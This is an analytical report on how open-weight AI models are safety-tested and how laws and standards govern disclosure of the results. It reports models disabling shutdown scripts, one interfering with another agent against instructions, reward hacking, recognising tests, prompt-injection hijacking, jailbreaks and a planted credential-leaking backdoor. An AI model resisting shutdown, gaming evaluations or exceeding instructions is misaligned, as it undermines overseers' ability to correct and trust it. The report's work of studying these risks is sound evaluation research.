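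Concordia AI found the model less dangerous than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat expert or other human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It had become much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but was still clearly worse at this than the other models.

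The safeguards were weaker than those results might suggest. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with guardrails, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails. In tests of whether it could be shut down, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

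Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It used the public API to run 34 evaluations of the model as an agent. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere.

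Fangcun and Concordia tested different models in different set-ups, so their similar figures of 39% and 40% don't confirm each other. Their lower figures are even less comparable, because Concordia's 12% shows the effect of guardrails and Fangcun's 2% shows the effect of an instruction that any user could add. The results do suggest that a company running either model as an agent should state plainly that shutdown is allowed, but should not rely on that instruction alone.

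It is also not certain which version of the weights Fangcun tested. Its tests ran from 4 to 25 October. In *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM, which makes software for running models, dates the first version to 9 September and the 1017 version to 17 October. Any tests from the first 13 days used the old version unless DeepSeek was already running the new one on its API. vLLM calls the October version a minor update, so the effect may be small.

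### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 to collect independent results for many models in one place. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA, pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

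One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, or getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst, but the highest rate iAfrica gives, 62.8%, was for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model. Because the score is an average of 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so the two Claude results could come almost entirely from a single scenario.

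The difference between open and closed models was clearer for prompt injection. Attackers hijacked Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, and 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that companies that host open-weight models themselves need to know how the models behave by default. These results help show that, although the closed models may have benefited from filters that self-hosted models lack.

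NVIDIA's partnership with Gray Swan evidently didn't protect its model from the worst published result, but Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the findings. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers evaluations they can cite in their model cards, along with safety training meant to be harder to remove from open weights. A tracker that finds open-weight models vulnerable therefore also advertises that training. The tracker's list of changes for 2 December mentions a Nemotron result labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently for a version with Gray Swan's own protection, so readers should treat that score as the company's test of its own product.

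### What each tester can see and might want to show

| Tester | What it can examine | What it might want to show |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, the developer | weights, training data, unreleased versions and use of its own service | that its model is capable and safe |
| Concordia AI, which DeepSeek paid | the model through an API, with and without guardrails | that it is rigorous, without frightening off clients |
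| Fangcun AI, which DeepSeek did not pay | the model through the public API | that the risks are serious and its expertise is useful |
| CAISI, a government centre | weights on its own processors, plus private tests | that American models lead |
| Anthropic, a rival of Z.AI | GLM-5.3's weights, including copies it modified | that open weights make hacking tools too easy to get |

Payment does not necessarily bias an evaluation. Concordia's fee did not depend on the result, DeepSeek had no veto, and the published findings include several unfavorable ones. But evaluators still have an incentive to be lenient, because a reputation for harsh reports may bring them fewer commissions. Developers can also commission a report only when they expect a good one. To detect this, readers would need to know which models a company did not submit for testing, and nobody publishes that information.

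An unpaid evaluator may also have clients. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Fangcun had worked on a risk review for Tencent, which makes competing models. Concordia had worked in September with Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparators in Concordia's report on DeepSeek. Both connections belong in a statement of interests, though neither shows that the results are biased. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that his company wanted to highlight problems common to large models and had not found any specific to DeepSeek. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and his conclusion is convenient for a Chinese AI industry under foreign criticism.

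Li also argues that outsiders can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones. He is right in principle, but both Fangcun and Concordia worked through an API, so they could have run much the same tests on a closed model. They could not modify the weights, so they could not measure what an attacker might get from V4 Pro after removing its refusals. CAISI ran the weights on processors it rented, and Anthropic modified GLM-5.3. Large models are expensive to run, which may be why the smaller organisations used the API.

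Developers of closed models sometimes give outsiders access before release, when the findings can still change the product. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine testers for one such release, including CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and tried to defeat the safeguards. No tester had continuous access for longer than three weeks. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged companies' external reviews "far from independent", and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that some safety frameworks lacked genuinely independent audits. Outsiders can test open-weight models for as long as they like, but Concordia's report on V4 Pro 0813 came out about three months after people could download the model.

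Private test questions protect against memorisation, but they also prevent the developer and everyone else from checking the test. When CAISI published DeepSeek V4's score on PortBench, it had not yet published a full description of the benchmark, so DeepSeek could not have shown that any of the questions were faulty. The best protection against faulty tests is agreement between testers with different interests. Concordia's monitoring platform is one attempt to supply regular results. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that the platform tracks models from 15 developers because companies' self-assessments aren't standardised and one-off outside tests don't show changes over time.

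### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every evaluation and still misbehave in use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports on a study by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. The laboratory gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI a test from Anthropic with fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Neo Research found that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to nearly the level in American models, among which Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80%.

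Both evaluations of DeepSeek found signs of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently in its shutdown tests and in a test of misaligned behaviour by agents, and advises caution about those results. Fangcun reports that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise the tests.

Recognising the test can change a model's score a lot. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and misbehaves in a share *m* of all runs. If it never misbehaves when it recognises the test, its rate in the other runs is *m*/(1 − *a*). With Concordia's 12% for shutdown with guardrails and an assumed *a* of 80%, that would be 0.12/0.2, or 60%. The score can also be too high. A model might disable a shutdown script because it treats the scenario as a story with nothing at stake, and its true rate in ordinary use could then be close to zero. Under the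 assumed *a* of 80%, the 12% alone is consistent with a true rate anywhere from near zero to 60%.

Testers usually detect test awareness by reading the model's reasoning, so they miss cases where the model doesn't write it down. Training models not to mention tests would make this worse by hiding the awareness, and OpenAI left the reasoning of gpt-oss unrestricted to avoid the same kind of problem. More realistic scenarios help, and attacks from real people, like those in Gray Swan's competitions, can help too. Keeping the questions private prevents memorisation, but a model can still detect that an unfamiliar scenario is artificial.

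Capability tests are less affected, because a model can't fake a working exploit. It can still refuse, hold back or look up the answer, so Concordia checked the logs for refusals and shortcuts. Concordia found few exact shortcuts, but the model sometimes searched for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

Evaluation awareness limits all five kinds of tester in the table, though not equally. DeepSeek can compare how a model behaves in tests with how it responds to real requests on the company's own service. Concordia, Fangcun, CAISI and Anthropic have no records from that service, and DeepSeek has none from the copies that people run on their own machines.

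## What laws and standards require

Developers and outside testers produced most of the published safety results for open-weight models voluntarily. Laws in Europe and California require some developers to test their models, but many of the results are kept on file or sent to a regulator, and people who download the weights may never see them. China's rules on political refusals, covered earlier, apply to public services, not model cards.

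### What the EU AI Act makes public

The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The chapter's duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that organisation is based. Offering weights for download counts as putting a model on the market.

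The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, lists four basic duties:

| What the provider prepares | Who gets it | Does the open-source exemption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including evaluation results | the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | yes |
| Information on capabilities and limitations | companies that build the model into their own systems | yes |
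| A policy for complying with copyright law | no recipient named | no |
| A summary of the training content | the public | no |

Only the summary of the training content has to be public. The AI Office has issued a mandatory template for it, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*. The summary describes data, not test results.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. The Commission also requires that the developer not monetise the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that monetisation includes charging for commercial use and collecting personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is collected strictly for security. Many open-weight models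 may therefore not qualify.

Under the exemption, a developer that gives away a model's weights may not have to record its evaluation results for regulators, while a company that sells access to an equally capable closed model must. The Commission exempts open models because it considers them transparent by nature. Anyone can work out a model's architecture from its files, but the files don't contain its test results.

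### Models presumed to pose systemic risk

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

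The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. These duties include adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. Protection against theft matters before release but makes little sense once the weights are public.

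The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines on thresholds and exemptions are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Meta has declined to sign. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form with fields for the model's name and size, the older models it builds on, its licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Tick boxes show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Signatories must keep each version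 of the documentation for ten years and normally answer those companies' requests for further information within 14 days. The Code only encourages signatories to consider making any of this information public.

The form has no field for evaluation results of any kind, including safety results, although Article 53 explicitly includes evaluation results in the technical documentation. A developer that fills in every field might therefore still not comply. The Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

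A separate chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers safety results for systemic-risk models. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for the AI Office. They must publish a summary, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and safeguards, only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards if published. A signatory could reasonably claim that a paragraph with no scores meets this commitment.

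Signatories also don't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This resembles the marginal-risk argument, but the Code is stricter because the reference model must count as safe. Checking the comparison requires results for both models, but the exception removes the duty to publish them for the new one.

The chapter is more useful on what to assess. It defines "model" to include the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so an open-weight developer shouldn't rely on the refusal rate of the released version. But this definition applies to the assessment, and the public summary may not include the results for those versions.

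### California and other US states

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. According to DLA Piper (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, the report covers basics such as intended uses and supported languages.

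*California § 22757.12* (2025) sets extra requirements for larger developers. They must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of that risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. This is the clearest legal duty to publish safety results in either jurisdiction, but it covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack that causes mass casualties. A developer could comply without reporting how often its model helps with scams or refuses harmless questions.

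Some assessments go to the state instead of the public (ZwillGen, 2025). California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations of SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025).

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations excludes most open-weight models. Chae and colleagues found that only a few models, all closed, were known or projected to exceed it. By the rule of thumb above, a model that used 100 billion parameters per token would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Developers often don't disclose training compute, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether SB 53 applies. It is unclear how California would collect a penalty from a foreign developer with no business in the state.

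New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. A report written for California may not satisfy either state.

### Three cases

| Release | Duties in the EU | Duties under SB 53 | Must a safety result be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large new model, 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations | all, including those for systemic risk | none | perhaps a high-level summary, if the developer signed the Code |
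| MAI-DS-R1 | probably none | none | no |
| Small open-source model | a training-data summary and copyright policy, or nothing | none | no |

The large model falls between the two thresholds. Its developer must test it and keep the results for the AI Office, but the Act's basic duties don't require the developer to show users the results. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must convince the Commission that it complies in some other way, and it is unsettled whether that would require a public summary. The Commission's new powers may already have encouraged disclosure. Concordia AI calls its November report on DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 a "systemic risk assessment", which is the Act's own term, and the report appeared three months after enforcement began. DeepSeek may have had other reasons for commissioning it.

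For MAI-DS-R1, the main question is whether Microsoft became the provider of a new model by training R1 further. The Commission presumes so only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Even if each of Microsoft's 460,000 training examples was 10,000 tokens long, a single pass would have taken about 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the threshold.

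Microsoft therefore probably had no duties under these rules, though it published a summary of its training data in December 2025. If it had crossed the threshold, it would have had to document only its own changes. A developer that crosses the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model, however, takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

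That overview puts the thresholds for modifications at a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for systemic-risk ones. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that these fixed figures apply only when nobody can find out the original model's compute. The one-third rule is only a presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission will judge case by case whether a change is significant, and that it expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

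The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the change affects safety. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals with about 2,200 hours of processor time. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a typical peak speed for such processors, that is at most 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a quarter of the lower fixed threshold. Someone who published such a copy would probably have no duty to document the change or test the result.

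A small model may fall outside the chapter altogether. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, below the 10²³ guideline, although the Commission can still treat the model as general-purpose if it is versatile enough. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is above the guideline. If that model's licence qualifies for the exemption, its developer must publish a training-data summary and have a copyright policy, but needn't keep any safety results for regulators.

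### STREAM: reporting dangerous-capability tests

The most detailed voluntary standard comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, in six groups:

- what threat the test relates to, and what score would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability
- the number and type of questions, and how the tester graded them
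- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how the tester tried to get the model's best performance
- average or maximum scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions
- the performance of human experts, or another comparison
- the developer's conclusions, what evidence would overturn them, and any notable disagreement about them

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting the minimum. For example, a developer gets half a point for printing one test question with a sample answer, and the other half for saying whether the question is typical. The developer can black out dangerous details. If it must leave out sensitive information entirely, it can give that information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

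STREAM grades only how developers report their tests, so a developer could score full marks for a thorough account of a badly designed test, or of a model that turned out to be dangerous. This is a particular limitation for open-weight models because none of STREAM's criteria requires a test of modified weights. A developer could test a model that refused most of the questions and still score well, provided it disclosed that the refusals were active. RAND's criteria, by contrast, cover which tests an open-weight developer should run.

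The standard also gives credit only for what is in the model report itself, so the gpt-oss card would get none for details of OpenAI's fine-tuning study of gpt-oss that appear only in the separate paper. This is strict, but it saves readers from searching for results.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for three closed models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, which left 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing in full how the tester drew out the model's abilities, and saying what would prove the conclusions wrong. The best-documented test in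 the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met five of 19.

These companies hadn't broken any commitment, since all three reports came out before STREAM. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard they were applying, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Their examples are more persuasive than their totals. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report therefore made o3 look no better than o1 at virology, probably because the easier format hid the improvement.

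Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models, so it showed progress but not that the model had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, but neither STREAM paper names a developer that has adopted the standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, gives its own advice in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It covers studies with human participants, which STREAM's first version leaves out, and recommends reporting the participants' expertise in biology and experience with the model.

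### Chae and colleagues' safety card

Chae and colleagues wrote their template for open-weight models. The developer first names the base model and any other model that generated training examples, graded answers or served as a teacher, and says whether each could have influenced the new model's abilities, style or refusals. For MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft would have had to list its internal models alongside R1, because those internal models helped write the training answers. Microsoft disclosed this in its announcement, but a standard field would make it much harder to miss.

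The template then covers the model's safety training and its behavior in practice. The developer reports how the model responds to direct requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, along with the judge used and the size of the test set. In a section on open-weight risks, the developer reports whether fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards and how much effort that takes. Anyone who modifies the model should replace the card and repeat the safety tests.

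Benchmark scores are optional. Chae and colleagues rightly argue that a model's safety properties can't be fully understood without knowing which other models shaped it, but knowing its origins doesn't tell a reader how it behaves. MAI-DS-R1 and R1 1776 both come from R1 but respond very differently to harmful requests. The template partly makes up for not requiring scores by giving "Refuses 95% of direct requests" as an example of an observed behaviour, which is effectively a benchmark result.

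The template has no field for over-refusal or for dangerous-capability tests in biology or chemistry, STREAM's strongest area. It was proposed in 2026, and Chae and colleagues name no developer that uses it.

### Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance for deployers

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. It covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. Help Net Security reports that the companies advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior". An organisation should use a cryptographic signature to check that its model file is the one the developer published, and record an open risk if there is no signature.

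A tampered model can behave normally in every test. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the model ran in a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. A good refusal score would not have revealed the backdoor. A signature on a model file shows only where the file came from, so it can't expose a backdoor that the original developer put there.

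The guidance also recommends continued monitoring for new misuse techniques, and controls that an organisation can update faster than the weights, such as filters, access limits and human oversight. Each organisation can test how the model behaves in its own product, but it can't find out what the developer trained the model on or which results the developer withheld. Microsoft and NVIDIA also publish open-weight models, and advice to deployers doesn't fill the gaps in their own model cards. The document is the first of a planned series, and Help Net Security mentions no organisations that have adopted it.

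### Where the standards conflict

The standards use "provenance" in two senses. Chae and colleagues mean the models and data that shaped a model's behaviour, while Microsoft and NVIDIA mean proof that a file is authentic. A signed file can still have an undisclosed history, and users can still receive a tampered copy of a fully documented model. The EU's Model Documentation Form has fields for both kinds of provenance. Companies that build on a model can see the list of earlier models it was built from. The form reserves the evidence of authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of the file, for regulators, even though Microsoft and NVIDIA advise the companies building on the model to check it.

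They also differ on how much to reveal about weaknesses. Chae and colleagues' template has a line for the most effective method of bypassing the model's safeguards. With open weights, publishing that method could help attackers exploit a flaw the developer can't fix in copies people already have. STREAM's solution, a statement from an independent body that has seen the details, would work here too.

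Safety terms in a model's licence can conflict with the EU's exemption from documentation requirements. Chae and colleagues want developers to list forbidden uses in the licence because a separate policy is hard to enforce. But the EU exempts only models released under free and open-source licences, and its Model Documentation Form puts licences that restrict use "to ensure ethical use" in a different category. A developer that banned weapons work in its licence might therefore have to prepare documentation that it could have avoided by allowing every use. The Commission could treat narrow safety restrictions as compatible with the exemption, but the courts have not yet decided the question.

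## Should safety results be published beside capability results?

Current law leaves most developers of open-weight models free to publish capability comparisons and nothing about safety. The argument for a stricter norm has five premises:

1. People choose an open-weight model partly by the results its developer publishes.
2. Capability scores alone leave out things those people need to know to deploy the model responsibly.
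3. The developer can run safety tests at an acceptable cost.
4. Users cannot easily get the results elsewhere.
5. Anyone who publishes a comparison to influence a choice should include what the people choosing need to know, if it is cheap to find out and hard to get elsewhere.

Therefore, a developer that publishes capability comparisons should publish safety results for the same models.

A developer might reject the fifth premise, arguing that it gives the weights away and owes its users nothing. But the argument applies only to developers that make comparisons. This is also its weakness, since a developer could comply by publishing no scores, though few would because good scores attract users. Still, a duty to test a model that could help someone build a weapon must rest instead on the danger to people who never chose the model.

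### How well the premises hold up

The evidence that published results influence choices is mostly indirect. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, write that scores shape decisions about adoption, but they don't measure this. Chae and colleagues found no relation between downloads and the amount of safety language in a card, which is a reason to doubt that users look for safety results, but the finding doesn't cover capability scores. The best evidence is what developers do. Microsoft published 21 rows of scores for three models, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought nobody would read them.

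There is much better evidence that capability scores miss important differences in safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, AgentHarm, asks a model to carry out harmful multi-step tasks, and the safety score is 1 minus the average share of each task that it completes. Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku score almost the same on the science test GPQA, at 33.2% and 33.3%, but their AgentHarm safety scores are 0.24 and 0.81. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a less capable model can score higher, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap between two models of similar ability. Similarly, MAI-DS-R1 and R1 are 0.3 points apart on MMLU but 23 points apart in attack success rate.

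Refusal tests and a modest tampering evaluation are cheap, though a study on the scale of OpenAI's is not. Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, on 53 models in about 1,050 processor-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's costs for modifying GLM-5.3, that comes to about $2,100. Testing a model as large as R1 would cost more than the average, because some of the 53 models were very small and they used at most 1,000 items from each benchmark. Even so, a company that can retrain a 671-billion-parameter model can afford the tests.

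Users can increasingly find safety results outside the model card, but mainly for well-known models and mainly after release. Gray Swan's tracker covers 78 models, while Hugging Face hosts thousands of modified ones. It is also difficult for users to test a large model themselves. Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1 at two bytes per weight, so the weights alone take up 1.34 terabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of sixteen 80-gigabyte processors. OpenRouter's page for MAI-DS-R1 has listed no host since December 2025.

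The conclusion also requires results "for the same models", because an attack success rate of 20.9% looks bad unless the reader also knows that the previous model's rate was 44.1%.

### When a safety score measures capability

Requiring safety results could backfire if the safety tests only measured capability again. A developer could train a larger model, get higher safety scores and advertise the increase as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this practice and presents a way to detect the benchmarks that allow it.

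They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, seven of which also appear in Microsoft's card. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of the 12 benchmarks on which the models differed most. The capability score of model *i* is

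*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ,

where *B*ᵢⱼ is its rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *v*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in all 12 sets of scores.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results:

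| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| ANLI | coping with sentences chosen to fool a model | 81.5 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | conversation that a language-model judge rates highly | 78.7 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | answering questions about people from the facts given | 76.8 |
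| CrowS-Pairs | not preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5 |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks | not producing harmful content | −28.4 to −42.8 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP | lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1 to −87.5 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. Researchers have used ANLI to test robustness, a safety property, but Microsoft lists it among its capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues' result suggests that Microsoft classified it correctly.

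A high correlation between capability and scores on a safety test means that more capable models usually score better, so a good score is weak evidence that the developer did any work on safety. The property being tested can still matter. A model that repeats fewer medical misconceptions is safer to consult, even if the improvement came from a larger training run. Equally capable models can still score differently. With a correlation of 80%, capability accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the rankings, and other factors account for the remaining 36%.

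A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. The estimates are also imprecise. For HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −31.4%, but with only 26 models the 95% interval runs from roughly −64% to 11%. The data therefore don't establish that more capable models are easier to jailbreak, but they make it very unlikely that HarmBench mainly measures capability.

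Microsoft's harmful-request result is therefore fairly safe from this objection, and more so because Microsoft compared MAI-DS-R1 with R1, the model it retrained. The two are about equally capable, so capability can't explain why MAI-DS-R1 gave less than half as many harmful answers. Any developer that retrains someone else's weights can guard against safetywashing simply by including the original model in the table.

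Later studies support Ren and colleagues' warning but also identify a different problem. Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks usually did, but benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often didn't, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated properties. But it means a developer could run several refusal tests and publish only the most flattering result.

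They also found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might get it wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for new commercial models.

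In the same study, models that refused more harmful requests had a strong tendency to refuse more harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. Microsoft published no over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell how much, if at all, refusals of ordinary users' harmless requests rose as harmful answers fell.

Wang and colleagues show how unstable such correlations are. Across 21 models, more capable ones tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. When they expanded the set to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. Among seven developers with at least three models each, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation that remained after adjusting for capability in this test, and 57% in a jailbreak test. Developers' choices evidently affect the results, although the study can't identify which ones.

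A poorly chosen scoring rule can be a worse problem than a correlation with capability. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe records of an agent's actions. It scores the model by F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this program, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

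The safetywashing objection is a sound reason to reject badly chosen tests, but not to stop publishing safety results. It also rules out a norm that lets each developer choose its own tests after seeing the scores.

### Other objections

A school or a bank that installs an open-weight model usually wants to keep its refusals, and needs to know how the model will respond to a reckless employee or a curious teenager. A published refusal rate helps with this, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves once someone has removed the refusals, which open weights make possible. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Such misuse is a good reason to label the refusal rate "as released" and to add a separate row for the modified weights.

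A more general complaint is that disclosure is a burden. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argued that compulsory notices often fail to inform the people they are meant to help. Chae and colleagues summarise the drawbacks Ben-Shahar and Schneider identified: the work of complying, the crowding out of more useful information, harm to competition, and a wider gap between more and less educated people. Disclosure could plausibly harm competition here, because Microsoft can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a university group can.

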